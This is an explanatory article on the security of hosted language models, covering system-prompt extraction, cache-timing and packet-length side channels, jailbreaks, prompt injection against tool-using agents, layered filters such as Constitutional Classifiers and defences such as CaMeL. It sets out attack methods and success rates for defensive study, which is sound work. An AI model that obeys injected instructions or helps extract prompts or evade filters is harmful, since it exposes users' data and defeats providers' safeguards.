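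The evidence is stronger where the researchers could check the answers. They scored similarity in meaning on a scale where 1 is a perfect match. The text from one Grok model scored 0.89 against the prompt published by its developer, xAI. For two coding assistants whose prompts appear in public source code, the scores were 0.87 and 0.67. These scores don't measure the share of words that were right, since two texts can have the same meaning but few words in common.

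Zheng and colleagues also wrote their own system prompts and tested two ways of protecting them. One was a simple instruction not to reveal the prompt, and the other described known extraction methods in detail and how to respond to each. The table shows how similar the recovered text was to the real prompt.

| Model | No protection | Simple instruction | Detailed instructions |
|---|---|---|---|
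| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.600 | 0.616 | 0.507 |
| GPT-5.2 | 0.783 | 0.754 | 0.612 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.702 | 0.652 | 0.578 |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 0.790 | 0.682 | 0.651 |
| Average | 0.719 | 0.676 | 0.587 |

The simple instruction lowered the average by only 6%, and Claude's score rose slightly. The detailed instructions lowered it by 18%, but the developer pays for the extra tokens in every request.

Instructing a model to keep its prompt secret is a weak defense because, as with prompt injection, nothing forces the model to follow that instruction over the user's message. The prompt also shapes the model's answers, so the answers can reveal its rules. If the furniture shop's assistant answers questions about deliveries and declines all others, a shopper can work out the main rule without seeing it. A filter that looks for the prompt's exact words would miss a paraphrase or a translation.

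For many developers, a leaked prompt is a minor loss. A leak matters more if the prompt lists the exceptions to a safety rule, because an attacker can then write a request that fits one of them.

A password in the prompt is a much greater risk, since a single leak could give an attacker access to whatever the password protects. The similarity scores don't show how often a model would repeat a password exactly, but the developer doesn't need to know if the password stays out of the prompt. The furniture shop's own program can keep the database password, check who is logged in, and give the model only that shopper's order, so no question can make the model reveal the password.

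## Can one customer learn what another customer is asking?

The furniture shop decides what goes into its prompts but has little control over what leaks through the provider's shared computers or the network. Other customers can measure how fast the service replies, and someone watching the network can see the size and timing of the encrypted packets.

### Why a familiar opening gets a faster reply

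A language model processes the whole prompt before it writes anything. For each token, it calculates lists of numbers, called keys and values, that it uses when processing later tokens. In the models behind chat services, these numbers depend only on the token itself and the tokens before it, so an opening produces the same numbers whatever follows. In prompt caching, a provider keeps these numbers and reuses them for later prompts with the same opening. The openings must match exactly from the first token, so the work done on "My sofa is late" can't be reused for "Hello, my sofa is late".

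Many requests begin with a long stretch of text that has been sent before. The furniture shop sends the same system prompt with every question, and a chat program resends the earlier conversation with every new message. *CacheProbe* (Fahey, 2026) reports that OpenAI charges 90% less for cached input tokens on its GPT-5 models. *Selective KV-Cache Sharing to Mitigate Timing Side-Channels in LLM Inference* (Chu, Shen and colleagues, 2025) lists how long providers keep the stored work, from about 5 minutes at Anthropic to hours or days at DeepSeek.

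Suppose the first token of a reply takes 450 milliseconds to arrive if the prompt's opening is new, and 200 milliseconds if the service has stored it. Network noise typically shifts each measurement by 150 milliseconds either way, so a single reading of 330 milliseconds could come from either case. The average of 25 independent readings is typically off by 150 ÷ √25 = 30 milliseconds. It would nearly always fall within 60 milliseconds of the true value, which is close enough to tell 200 from 450.

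### An audit of 17 providers

In September and early October 2024, Gu, Li and colleagues used such timings to test 17 commercial providers (*Auditing Prompt Caching in Language Model APIs*, 2025). They played both victim and attacker. The victim sent a prompt of 5,000 random letters, each counted as one token. The attacker then sent a prompt with the same first 4,750 letters and a different ending, and timed how long the first token of the reply took to arrive. They collected 250 of these timings and, for comparison, 250 for entirely new random prompts.

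They compared the two sets with a Kolmogorov–Smirnov test, which measures the largest gap between the shares of replies in each set that had arrived by the same moment. If 80% of the replies to repeated openings arrive within 300 milliseconds but only 15% of the others do, the gap at that point is 65 percentage points. The researchers reported caching only if a gap that large had less than a 1 in 100 million chance of arising without caching. With 250 timings in each set, the gap had to be roughly 27 points. They used a stricter threshold when they ran several tests on one service.

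The researchers first tested whether a user's prompts sped up that user's later ones. If so, they tested two users in the same organisation, where the provider supported organisations, and then two unrelated customers. They detected caching at 8 of the 17 providers. Unrelated customers shared a cache at 7 of these: Azure, Deep Infra, Fireworks, Lepton, OpenAI, Perplexity and Replicate. Anthropic, and OpenAI for its chat model, shared caches only within an organisation, as both companies' documentation said.

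The 8 is a lower bound. DeepSeek also cached prompts, and its replies included the number of tokens read from the cache, but Gu and colleagues found no difference in timing. Some of the detected leaks would be harder to exploit than others. For the embedding models at OpenAI and Azure, which turn text into lists of numbers for uses such as search, the victim had to send the same prompt 25 times before the test detected sharing. For most of the other services, one was enough.

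The researchers told the affected providers in October 2024 and gave them at least 60 days before publishing. To their knowledge, at least five made changes, such as ending sharing between organisations or correcting their documentation. OpenAI fixed the sharing in its embedding model before the paper appeared.

Gu and colleagues also concluded from the timings that OpenAI's text-embedding-3-small, if it is a Transformer like most language models, processes each token using only the ones before it, a detail OpenAI had not disclosed. The model answered faster when only the opening matched, and the embedding it returned still changed with the ending, so the service wasn't just repeating a stored result. In some embedding models, every token affects every other token, so a new ending would change the numbers for the opening and make the stored work useless.

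### What a timing attacker must already guess

The attacker can infer from a fast reply only that somebody recently sent a prompt with the same opening. The attacker has to supply that opening exactly, starting from the first token. In the audit, detection was fairly reliable for prompts of about 1,000 tokens or more, but fell towards chance as prompts got shorter.

An attacker also can't repeat a measurement as freely as an auditor, who can start each one with a new random prompt. The attacker's first probe puts the guessed opening into the cache, so a second probe may be fast even if no one else has sent that text. Waiting for the entry to expire helps only if the victim keeps sending the same text, as a business does with its system prompt.

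In principle, an attacker could recover an unknown prompt by trying every possible next token, keeping the one that gets a faster reply, and repeating. Chu and colleagues list published attacks that needed between 113 and 306 requests per token and succeeded in 89% to 99% of cases. At 113 requests per token, a 100-token prompt would take 11,300 requests, or more than nine hours at 20 requests a minute. Gu and colleagues failed to make this work on real services because they could not reliably detect one additional cached token, and one wrong guess makes all later guesses useless. They note that the 113-request attack ran locally without network delays, used knowledge of what the prompts were likely to be, and cleared the cache between measurements.

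Templates are a more realistic target. Suppose a clinic's software starts each prompt with a patient's name, followed by 2,000 tokens of standard instructions that an attacker has obtained. If the attacker guesses the right name, the service can reuse its work on all 2,000 tokens, compared with almost none for a wrong guess. If the name came after the instructions, right and wrong guesses would differ by only a few tokens' work. *Governing the KV Cache* (2026) states that whatever varies earliest in the prompt determines how much of the cache is exposed.

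### Gateways that put many customers behind one account

In November and December 2025, Fahey repeated the audit on one model each from OpenAI, Groq and Fireworks. When he connected to the providers directly, he found no cache sharing between accounts. He then connected through OpenRouter, a gateway that passes its users' requests to many providers. OpenRouter normally logs in with its own credentials, so the provider treats all these users as one customer and lets them share a cache.

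Through the OpenRouter gateway, one user's prompts affected another's replies at all three providers. Groq's replies included a count of cached tokens, which showed a 100% hit rate in the cross-account test. At Fireworks, the first token took 386 milliseconds on average when the opening of the prompt was cached and 428 when it was new. At OpenAI, 4.8% of the replies reported cached tokens that must have come from another user's prompt. The sharing disappeared when each user gave OpenRouter their own key for the provider.

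The study is small, and some of the probabilities in its text don't match its table. OpenAI's 4.8% would not count as a detection under Fahey's own rule, which required cached tokens in more than half of the replies. But the prompts began with 3,891 random letters, which two users would never send by coincidence, so even a few hits suggest a leak. Attackers also no longer need to measure response times if the service reports how many tokens came from the cache. Fahey told OpenRouter about the problem in November 2025. The company acknowledged the report and asked to see his code, but he received no response after giving it access.

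*KeyPooling* (2026) examines the same weakness across relay services. It also uses the reported token counts, which network noise can't distort. Both studies suggest that the remaining risk comes more from intermediaries that pool their customers than from large providers' own accounts. The furniture shop is a small intermediary too. All its shoppers share one account, so giving each account its own cache doesn't separate one shopper from another.

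### Reading replies from packet lengths

When a service streams a reply token by token, encryption hides each token's text but not its length, because each encrypted packet is a fixed number of bytes longer than the token it carries. If that number is 60, the reply "Your sofa is late." arrives in packets of 64, 65, 63, 65 and 61 bytes. An observer on the same Wi-Fi network or at an internet provider can subtract 60 from each size to get token lengths of 4, 5, 3, 5 and 1, counting spaces.

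"This lamp is gone." has the same lengths, so the numbers alone don't identify the sentence. In *What Was Your Prompt?*, Weiss, Ayzenshteyn and colleagues (2024) narrowed the possibilities by training two language models to turn sequences of lengths into sentences. One guessed the reply's opening segment, roughly a sentence, and the other guessed each later segment, using the previous guess as context. They trained both on replies from GPT-4, whose stock phrases made its answers more predictable. A model trained on ordinary web text instead inferred the topic of only 5% of openings.

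In a test on 10,000 responses without network errors, the attack accurately reconstructed 29% of first segments and inferred the topic of 55%. The paper's headline result presents these figures as shares of responses. For whole responses, the attack inferred 38% of topics and closely reconstructed about 5%. On captured traffic from OpenAI and Microsoft, it inferred the topic of 18% to 53% of first segments. The lowest figure was for OpenAI's API, which sent tokens in pairs.

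The standard for inferring a topic was also generous, because a guess counted as successful if a program rated its meaning as similar enough to the original. One successful guess changed a sentence about food and mental focus into one about food and weight loss. An observer would know that the user had asked about diet but would be wrong about why. The first segment of a reply still matters, because assistants often restate the question there.

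### Recognising a topic in encrypted traffic

An observer can learn whether someone is discussing a particular subject without reconstructing any text. In *Whisper Leak*, McDonald and Bar Or (2025) of Microsoft tested this on 28 models from several providers. They wrote 100 versions of a question about whether money laundering is legal and sent each version 100 times, along with 11,716 unrelated questions from Quora. They then trained classifiers to tell the two groups apart from the sizes of the encrypted packets and the time between them.

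The paper projects that if only one conversation in about 10,000 concerned money laundering, an observer could find 20% of those conversations without flagging any others for 17 of the 28 models.

The claim "without flagging anyone else" rests on a small test. Judging by the paper's percentages, each test included only about 2,300 unrelated conversations. If the classifier had wrongly flagged one of them, fewer than 5% of the flagged conversations in the projection would have been about money laundering. The comparison questions were also on miscellaneous topics, so the test barely measured whether the classifier could tell money laundering from tax evasion. McDonald and Bar Or advise a cautious reading, but they also expect that an observer with more training data, or several conversations from the same person, could do better.

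Sending tokens in groups did not fully protect the models. Google, Anthropic and Alibaba already grouped tokens, probably to reduce network traffic rather than for security. Gemini 1.5 Flash sent about 55 tokens at a time, yet the best classifier still scored 83.5% against it, where 100% is perfect and guessing gets about 50%. Classifiers scored above 97% against many models that sent one token at a time.

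Cloudflare began adding random padding to its replies in 2024, in response to the attack by Weiss and colleagues. McDonald and Bar Or notified providers of their findings in June 2025. OpenAI and xAI introduced fixes in August, Mistral in September and Microsoft in October. OpenAI and Microsoft add a field of random length to each streamed message. Some other providers declined to make changes, and several had not answered by November 2025. All the attack results above predate these fixes.

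### What protection costs

The table compares the main fixes. The first three address caching and the others address network traffic. The scores for the network fixes use the same scale as above and come from tests on GPT-4o mini, where the fixes were less effective than on most models.

| Fix | Protection | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Separate cache for each customer | Stops one customer from detecting another's prompts | First token 2% to 39% slower in tests on two Llama 2 models |
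| Selective sharing (SafeKV) | Blocked over 94% of attempts to detect sensitive text, on average | First token 12% slower on one large model, against 50% with separate caches |
| Delaying cached replies | Hides the time difference, but not reported token counts | Customers lose the faster reply |
| Random padding | Attack score fell from 97.5% to 92.9% | More data to send |
| Groups of five tokens | Attack score fell from 98.2% to 94.8% | Text appears in bursts |
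| Fake packets | Attack score fell from 98.1% to 93.3% | Two to three times the traffic |

Separate caches are the simplest fix for timing leaks, but researchers disagree about how much of the benefit of caching would be lost. Gu and colleagues expect providers to keep much of it, because different users seldom send the same long opening. Chu and colleagues found that 9% to 63% of the work in three collections of prompts could be reused between users. *CacheSolidarity* (2026) cites a figure of up to 30%. The loss depends on the traffic. If most of the overlap comes from one developer's system prompt, giving each developer's account its own cache preserves the saving, but that developer's users still share a cache.

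SafeKV, the system that Chu and colleagues built, tries to share only harmless text. It treats every new entry as private, then checks it in the background:

1. Fixed rules look for patterns such as phone numbers and email addresses.
2. A small language model looks for personal details that the rules miss.
3. If the small model is unsure, the main model reads the entry together with the recent conversation.

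SafeKV shares a cache entry only if it passes these checks, and makes it private again if later requests look like probing. On DeepSeek-R1, SafeKV added a 34% delay, compared with 118% for separate caches. It also processed 1.36 to 2.66 times as many tokens per second as separate caches did.

The weak point is deciding what counts as sensitive. The tests used personal information such as names and account numbers, but a company's plan to buy a rival might contain none. The small model's accuracy fell from about 97% to roughly 50% on longer prompts where sensitivity depended on context. The paper is also inconsistent about whether the monitor reacts to an unusually wide or an unusually narrow spread of users. A provider that promises confidentiality would have reason to prefer separate caches. *Isonomy* (2026) claims to isolate every request at nearly the speed of full sharing. If others confirm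 this, there would be much less reason to share selectively.

Delaying cached replies gives up most of the benefit of caching. In the earlier example, the provider would have to hold back every 200-millisecond reply until about 450 milliseconds had passed. The provider would still save computing time, but the customer would wait as long as without a cache. Random delays are no better, because an attacker can average out small ones over repeated measurements, and large ones slow everyone down. Neither kind of delay helps if the service reports how many tokens came from the cache or shows the discount on the bill.

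Developers can protect themselves without waiting for the provider. They can use their own key with a gateway, or begin each user's prompts with a long random string that nobody else could guess. The string prevents matches with other users' prompts, but the service then has to process the system prompt afresh for each user.

Padding hides token lengths from a network observer but leaves their timing visible. Models write some passages faster than others, and McDonald and Bar Or cite earlier work showing that these variations can reveal properties of a conversation. They still judge that padding probably keeps the attack from being a practical threat for now. Sending tokens in groups of five removed most of the risk for most of the models they tested, but did little for GPT-4o mini. *A Large-Scale Benchmark and Risk Assessment of Traffic Analysis Attacks* (2026) argues that effective defences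 must disguise packet sizes, timing and bursts together, because an attacker can combine whatever signals remain. A service could also send the whole reply at once. An observer would then see only its total length and arrival time, but the user would have to wait for the full reply before reading any of it.

### Sharing the chips themselves

Customers with separate caches can still share hardware. *LLMs in Cloud* (2026) notes that workloads on one machine may still share memory connections, processor caches and power supplies, so one workload can slow another down or reveal something about it. A provider could give each customer their own chips, but many of those chips would sit idle between requests.

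Some cloud companies instead divide a graphics processor into partitions and rent out each one. *PAGE404* (2026) reports a way to break the isolation between users of a shared processor, and cites another 2026 attack on the partitioned caches of NVIDIA chips. Such attacks generally require running a program on the shared chip. An API customer can only send prompts, so these attacks are a greater concern for a company that rents part of a processor to run its own model.

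Hardware that encrypts data during computation helps protect a customer's data from other customers as well as from the provider. *When Agents Handle Secrets* (2026) cites a slowdown of 4% to 8% from this encryption on NVIDIA's H100. The encryption doesn't necessarily hide the pattern of memory reads as a model generates each token, and researchers have not yet systematically studied how much another customer could learn from that pattern.

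## Why is it hard to control what a hosted language model says?

Giving every customer a separate cache and padding every packet don't stop a model from writing something its provider has forbidden. Nobody can check in advance how a model will answer every request, because there are too many. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, there are 10⁵⁰ possible ten-token prompts. Most are gibberish, but there are far too many sensible ones to test, and real prompts can run to thousands of tokens. An image classifier also accepts countless inputs, but it can only return a label from a fixed list, whereas a language model can return any text.

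Providers train their models to refuse harmful requests, but they also train them to be helpful. *Jailbroken* (2023) calls the conflict between these goals "competing objectives". A nurse and a poisoner might use the same words to ask what dose of a painkiller is dangerous, so training the model to refuse the poisoner would also make it refuse the nurse. An attacker tries to word a harmful request so that the training to help outweighs the training to refuse.

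Safety training also covers fewer situations than the model's abilities do, which *Jailbroken* calls "mismatched generalization". In pretraining, a model learns from text on almost every subject and in almost every style, but for safety training somebody has to produce examples and decide on the right reply to each. The model may therefore be able to carry out requests of a kind that its safety training never included. *A Domain-Based Taxonomy of Jailbreak Vulnerabilities in Large Language Models* (2025) describes these two causes as a prominent hypothesis, and adds that researchers still don't fully understand why safeguards fail under particular attacks.

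Finally, as in the furniture shop's request, instructions and data reach the model as the same kind of token. A conventional program can send a database a command and a customer's name separately, so nothing typed in the name field can run as a command. Zhou and colleagues describe several ways to train a language model to treat instructions and data differently, for example by putting reserved markers around data and training the model to ignore any instructions between them. This makes the model more likely to ignore instructions in a web page, but because the behavior is learned, an unusual input may get around it.

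### Jailbreaks and prompt injection

The user is the attacker in a jailbreak, but in prompt injection the user is usually honest and the attacker is a third party who wrote something the model reads.

| | Jailbreak | Prompt injection by a third party |
|---|---|---|
| Attacker | The user | The author of a page, email, document or tool response |
| Main victim | The provider, or whoever the answer helps to harm | The user or the developer |
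| What the attacker sees | Every reply | Often nothing |
| Account that sends the request | The attacker's | The victim's |

Some cases fall between the two. A shopper who gets the furniture shop's assistant to write school essays overrides the developer's instructions without necessarily breaking the provider's rules. Researchers call this direct prompt injection.

Jailbreaks are sold commercially. Zhou and colleagues cite a study of 212 malicious services on underground markets. These services either used jailbreak prompts on public APIs or ran models without safety training. A stricter API may therefore push some criminals to models without safety training rather than stop them. Stricter APIs matter most for tasks that only the strongest hosted models can do.

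Prompt injection became more dangerous when developers began connecting models to tools. An attacker who hijacks an agent, which is a model that can take actions, may make it send email or make payments, whereas hijacking a text-only assistant changes only what it writes. In an early benchmark that Zhou and colleagues cite, injected instructions succeeded 24% of the time against an agent based on GPT-4. An attacker may also just want to inflate the victim's bill.

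Between July and October 2026, the security company Ox Security looked for such attacks in more than 540,000 software components shared online, including MCP servers, which give agents access to tools through a common standard. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *Researchers Find a New AI Attack Path*, 22% of the servers that Ox Security flagged as suspicious contained prompt injection or a related attack called tool poisoning. This figure covers only the flagged servers, so it doesn't show how common these attacks are among all MCP servers.

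### The layers a provider can add

A provider can combine several safeguards, so that an attacker has to get past all of them:

- Refusal training teaches the model itself to turn down harmful requests. It needs no extra computation per request, but customers who fine-tune the model can weaken it.
- An input filter checks the prompt before the model answers.
- An output filter checks the reply as the model writes it. It can catch an attack that the input filter missed, because the forbidden content has to appear in the reply.
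- Account monitoring looks for customers who repeatedly set off the filters. The provider can then investigate them, restrict them or close their accounts.

In *Constitutional Classifiers*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025) measured how much protection some of these layers add. In a sample of prompts that testers had written to attack Anthropic's model, Claude, about 16% succeeded against a version without safety training and about 14% against the normal version. An input filter reduced the rate to 2%, and adding an output filter reduced it to 0.5%. The rate was already low without safety training, probably because the testers had reworded many questions so heavily that they no longer asked for anything harmful.

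Safety training made little difference in this test, but a newer model might do better. OpenAI reports that in its tests of jailbreaks for cyberattacks, GPT-6 Astra refused 91.5% of requests, compared with 59% for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI supplements this training with classifiers and later detection. According to OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), the company also trained Astra to refuse a wider range of requests from users it has flagged as potentially high risk.

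These layers were designed mainly for jailbreaks, and some of them work poorly against prompt injection. Account monitoring would flag the victim, since the injected text arrives through an honest customer's account. An output filter that screens for weapons or hate speech would not normally block an ordinary-looking email, even if the agent is sending it to the wrong person.

### How Anthropic tested its filters

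Sharma and colleagues named their filters after a "constitution", a plain-language list of what to allow and what to block. For chemical weapons, the list allows explanations of high-school chemistry but blocks help with acquiring restricted chemicals. A language model without safety training generates requests and replies for each category. A program then translates and rewords them, and adds examples of known attacks. The researchers train the filters on this material and on harmless text, so they can cover a new danger by changing the list and generating new examples.

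After each token, the output classifier estimates how likely the complete reply is to be harmful. If the estimate passes a threshold, the service stops the reply.

The best-known results come from two versions. The first was a prototype that covered chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Anthropic offered up to $15,000 for a universal jailbreak, meaning a single strategy that would get detailed answers to all ten forbidden questions. An estimated 183 active participants spent more than 3,000 hours trying, and none succeeded. But the prototype refused about 44% of ordinary traffic, which made it impractical to deploy.

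One report looked like a success until the researchers found an error in the software around the filter: the service could send up to 128 more tokens after the filter flagged a reply.

The second version covered only chemical weapons. In a post with the same title as its paper *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), Anthropic reports that 86% of 10,000 synthetic attacks succeeded without the filters and 4.4% with them. The filters increased the refusal rate by 0.38 percentage points and computing costs by 23.7%. The increase in refusals, about 19 in 5,000 conversations, was not statistically significant.

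The 3,000 hours of testing are therefore not evidence about the version that achieved 4.4%. In a week-long public test in February 2025, though, 339 participants spent about 3,700 hours attacking filters for chemical weapons content, trying to get answers to eight questions. Nobody got answers to all eight in the first five days, but four participants did in the last two, one of them with a universal jailbreak.

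The public test was easier than a real attack in two ways. Participants learned from an automatic grader whether an answer was detailed enough to count, while a real attacker might have to try the instructions to find out. Anthropic also left the filters unchanged all week, although in normal use it could have updated them after the first successful attacks.

### A cheaper filter with two stages

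The original filters checked the request and the reply separately, and attackers found ways to exploit this. For example, the reply "Use twice as much next time" could refer to salt or an explosive, and a filter that checks only the reply can't distinguish the two. In *Constitutional Classifiers++*, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) replaced the two filters with an "exchange classifier" that checks the reply together with the request. It was more reliable but needed 50% more computation than the original pair.

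Putting a smaller classifier in front of the large one reduced the compute needed. The small classifier checked every exchange and passed anything suspicious to the large one, which made the final decision. The small classifier could raise false alarms quite often, because each one led only to a second check. It used about a third as much compute as the large one and passed on about 10% of traffic. If checking an exchange takes 1 unit of compute with the small classifier and 3 with the large one, the average is 1 + 10% of 3, or 1.3 units, compared with 3 for using the large one every time.

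In the final version, the first stage is a linear probe. While a language model writes, each of its layers produces a list of intermediate numbers. The probe is a linear classifier that takes these numbers as input. Since the model has to calculate them anyway, the probe adds very little computation. In an example based on Google's open Gemma 3 models, it needs about 377,000 operations per token, compared with 8 billion for a small separate classifier. Only someone with access to the model's internals can add a probe, so API customers have to rely on the provider for it.

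The probe's score is averaged over several tokens, which keeps one odd word from setting it off. If the average is high enough, the second classifier checks the exchange too, and the system combines the two scores:

final score = 0.55 × probe's score + 0.45 × classifier's score

The combination works better than either score alone because the probe and the classifier tend to make different mistakes.

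The table compares the four systems. A jailbreak counts as a serious flaw if it got the model to answer more than five of eight forbidden questions with at least half the detail an unprotected model would give.

| System | Computing cost, relative to the first row | Serious flaws found | Attempts | Ordinary traffic refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate input and output filters | 100% | 13 | 695,000 | 0.073% |
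| Exchange classifier | 150% | 2 | 226,000 | 0.038% |
| Two classifiers in stages | 27.8% | 5 | 569,000 | 0.036% |
| Probe, then classifier | 3.5% | 1 | 198,000 | 0.050% |

The final system clearly saves computation. Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* reports that it uses about 1% as much as running the model does. The evidence that it is also the hardest to break is much weaker, because testers found so few flaws. If it had the same flaw rate as the system in the third row, testers would still have found at most one flaw in 198,000 attempts about 48% of the time. Even at the rate in the first row, they would have done so about 12% of the time.

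Anthropic also says that refusals fell by 87%, from 0.38% in the 2025 paper to 0.05%. The fall is about a third when compared with the separate filters in the table, which refused 0.073% of traffic. The two systems in between refused less traffic than the final one.

Testers spent more than 1,700 hours on the final system without finding a universal jailbreak. They hadn't found one for the two-stage system in the third row either, but experts outside the bounty programme later did, with considerable effort and automated tools. The UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests models, also found a universal jailbreak for GPT-5.5's safeguards against cyberattacks, according to Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation*. The jailbreak worked on every malicious request that OpenAI had supplied for the test. GPT-5.5 is older than GPT-6 Astra, so this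 doesn't show how well Astra's safeguards would resist jailbreaks.

A successful jailbreak can also make the model less useful to the attacker. Cunningham and colleagues tested Claude Opus 4 on difficult science questions with two jailbreak methods, and its accuracy fell from 74% to 49% with one and to 32% with the other. The large difference between the two worries them because it suggests that attackers could find methods that reduce accuracy less.

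### Ten thousand false alarms a day

Suppose a service receives 10 million requests a day, of which 100 are malicious. Its filter catches 95% of the malicious requests and wrongly flags 0.1% of the others.

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Malicious | 95 | 5 | 100 |
| Harmless | about 10,000 | about 9,989,900 | 9,999,900 |

The filter classifies 99.9% of all requests correctly, but more than 99% of the requests it flags are harmless. Reviewing each flagged request for two minutes would take about 42 employees working eight hours a day. If the service refused flagged requests automatically, it would refuse about 10,000 harmless ones.

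The 0.05% false-alarm rate that Cunningham and colleagues measured for their final system would produce about 5,000 false alarms a day, and the prototype's 44% would produce 4.4 million. Some customers would be refused more often than others. Sharma and colleagues found a more noticeable increase in refusals on chemistry questions, so a chemistry teacher would get more of them than a novelist would.

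False alarms also complicate account monitoring. If the filter wrongly flags 0.1% of harmless requests, a business that sends 100,000 of them a day would set it off about 100 times, more than an attacker who makes 50 attempts. So the provider has to check both the number and the share of an account's requests that the filter flags. Even then, the provider can miss an attacker who uses somebody else's account. All the furniture shop's shoppers share one account, so one shopper's attempts would be a tiny part of its traffic, and closing the account would punish the shop.

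### One success in a thousand attempts

An attacker who fails can try again. If each attempt succeeds with probability p and the attempts are independent, the chance of at least one success in n attempts is:

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

If p, the chance that a single attempt succeeds, is 1 in 1,000, the chance that 1,000 attempts all fail is 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰, or 37%. The attacker therefore has a 63% chance of succeeding at least once. At 20 requests a minute, 1,000 attempts take 50 minutes.

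Account monitoring can make repeated attempts much harder. If the provider flagged every failed attempt and closed an account after 20 of them, 1,000 attempts would require about 50 accounts. Charging for blocked requests, as Anthropic now does in some areas, is a smaller obstacle.

Repeated attempts also help an attacker when a task has several steps. To illustrate the value of their filters, Sharma and colleagues assume that an attacker has a 60% chance of getting a detailed answer about each step of a scientific process. The chance of getting all ten answers for a ten-step process is then 0.6¹⁰, or about 0.6%. With two independent tries at each step, the chance rises to 84% per step and about 17% for all ten.

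Published tests of prompt injection show that real attempts are not fully independent. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* and Schneier on Security's *Anthropic's Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection* (2026) give results from benchmarks by the security company Gray Swan. VentureBeat gives Anthropic's results for Claude Opus 4.6 operating a computer through its graphical interface. The fourth column applies the formula to the success rate for a single attempt.

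| Model | Success with one attempt | Number of attempts | Expected if independent | Reported |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 4.7% | 10 | 38% | 33.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 4.7% | 100 | 99% | 63% |
| Claude Opus 4.6, without added safeguards | 17.8% | 200 | nearly 100% | 78.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0.5% | 15 | 7% | 5.5% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 0.2% | 15 | 3% | 2.0% |

The reported rates are all lower than the formula predicts, especially after many attempts, probably because some situations are much easier to attack than others. Suppose that attacks on Opus 4.5 had a 7.5% chance of success in 63% of situations and never succeeded in the rest. The success rates would then be 4.7% for one attempt, 34% for ten and 63% for 100, very close to the reported results. Other mixtures could fit too. A provider that reports only the rate for one attempt leaves out most of what a persistent attacker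 could achieve.

An attack's success depends on the setting as well as the number of attempts. In a restricted coding environment, all 200 attempts on Opus 4.6 failed. In the graphical interface, 57.1% of attacks had succeeded by the 200th attempt, even with added safeguards.

Prompt-injection defences improved a good deal in 2026. Schneier on Security quotes results of a Gray Swan test from Anthropic's report on Opus 5. Attackers succeeded within 15 attempts 2.0% of the time against Opus 5, 16.5% against Meta's Muse Spark and 20.0% against GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI has since released Astra, which it calls significantly more robust to prompt injection than Sol.

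The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* reports that no attack on Opus 5 succeeded in 129 browser scenarios. If each scenario were a single independent attempt, a model with a true failure rate of 2% would still pass all 129 about 7% of the time. The test therefore makes a high failure rate unlikely, but an agent that reads thousands of pages a day could still be vulnerable. OpenAI had said the previous December that prompt injection might never be fully solved.

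### Why testing against more attacks may not help

Developers often use automated tools to attack their own agents, then retrain the agents on the attacks that worked. Help Net Security's *Your AI red team may be finding the same prompt injection* (2026) describes an experiment that compared two such tools on a small model. One succeeded on 68.75% of 560 practice tasks and produced 7,132 successful attacks. The other succeeded on 33.39% and produced 4,282.

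The researchers retrained a copy of the model on each collection and tried three new attacks on both copies. The most successful attack hijacked the copy trained on the larger collection in 19 of 40 tasks, and the other copy in 11. Forty tasks is a small sample, but the larger collection also gave worse protection in three of the four setups they tried. The researchers think the tools kept rewording a few successful tricks, so thousands of attacks taught the model about only a few weaknesses.

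The researchers' own system rewards the attacking tool for finding new kinds of attack and trains the agent to check whether each action serves the user's request. After this training, ready-made attacks worked less than 0.5% of the time on average in a standard test. Attackers who revised their text over about 250 tries succeeded on up to 10% of 40 tasks the researchers had chosen as weak spots.

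A defence can also stop an attack by preventing the agent from doing its job. PromptGuard, a filter that discards suspicious documents, blocked slightly more attacks than the new system in one test. But it also discarded documents the agent needed, so the agent finished only 16% of the users' tasks while under attack. A defence's success rate is of little use unless the developer also measures how many tasks the agent completes.

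Zhou and colleagues report that in 2025, researchers who adapted their attacks to each defence defeated all twelve published defences they tested, most of them more than 90% of the time. Of the 20 defences in the survey that aim to keep a model to its rules, only five had been fully tested against adaptive attackers before publication, and eight had not been tested against them at all.

### Limiting what untrusted text can cause

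Filters and training are meant to make a model recognise an attack. A structural defence instead uses ordinary software to limit the consequences if the model is fooled. Zhou and colleagues describe one example, CaMeL, which uses two models and an interpreter, a program that carries out written instructions exactly.

Suppose a shopper tells the furniture shop's assistant, "Find out when my sofa will arrive and email me the date." CaMeL would handle the request in four steps:

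1. A "privileged" model sees only the shopper's request. It writes a short program: open the courier's page, find the delivery date, and email the date to the shopper.
2. The interpreter runs the program and keeps track of where each piece of data came from.
3. A "quarantined" model reads the courier's page and returns the date. It can't choose or use any tools.
4. Before sending the email, the interpreter checks that the shop's rules allow data from the courier's page to go to that address.

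If the page contains a hidden instruction to send the shopper's details elsewhere, the quarantined model might try to follow it. But it can only return text in the place where the program expects a date. It can't add a second email or change the recipient, because the privileged model wrote those steps without seeing the page. This protection doesn't depend on how well either model resists injection, and a developer can add it to a commercial API without the provider's help.

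*Operationalizing CaMeL* (2025) compares CaMeL with a sandbox, which restricts the kinds of action an agent can take. If a sandbox allows email, an injected instruction can still make the agent send private data in a plausible message. CaMeL can allow email but block a particular message because of where its contents came from.

The attacker can still put a false date on the page, and the shopper will receive it. Zhou and colleagues describe a defense against this called RobustRAG, which has the model answer from each document separately and then combines the answers. If a system took the majority of five answers, for example, one or two false documents could not change the result. This works only when several independent documents cover the same question, but the courier may be the only source for a delivery date.

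CaMeL's main drawback is inflexibility. If the shopper says, "Follow the steps on the courier's page to rebook my delivery", the privileged model can't write the program in advance, because the steps are on the untrusted page. Taking the steps from the page would remove the protection. The same problem arises when someone asks an agent to read their email and do whatever the messages require. A developer can use CaMeL for tasks with a predictable sequence of steps, but has to redesign the others or accept more risk.

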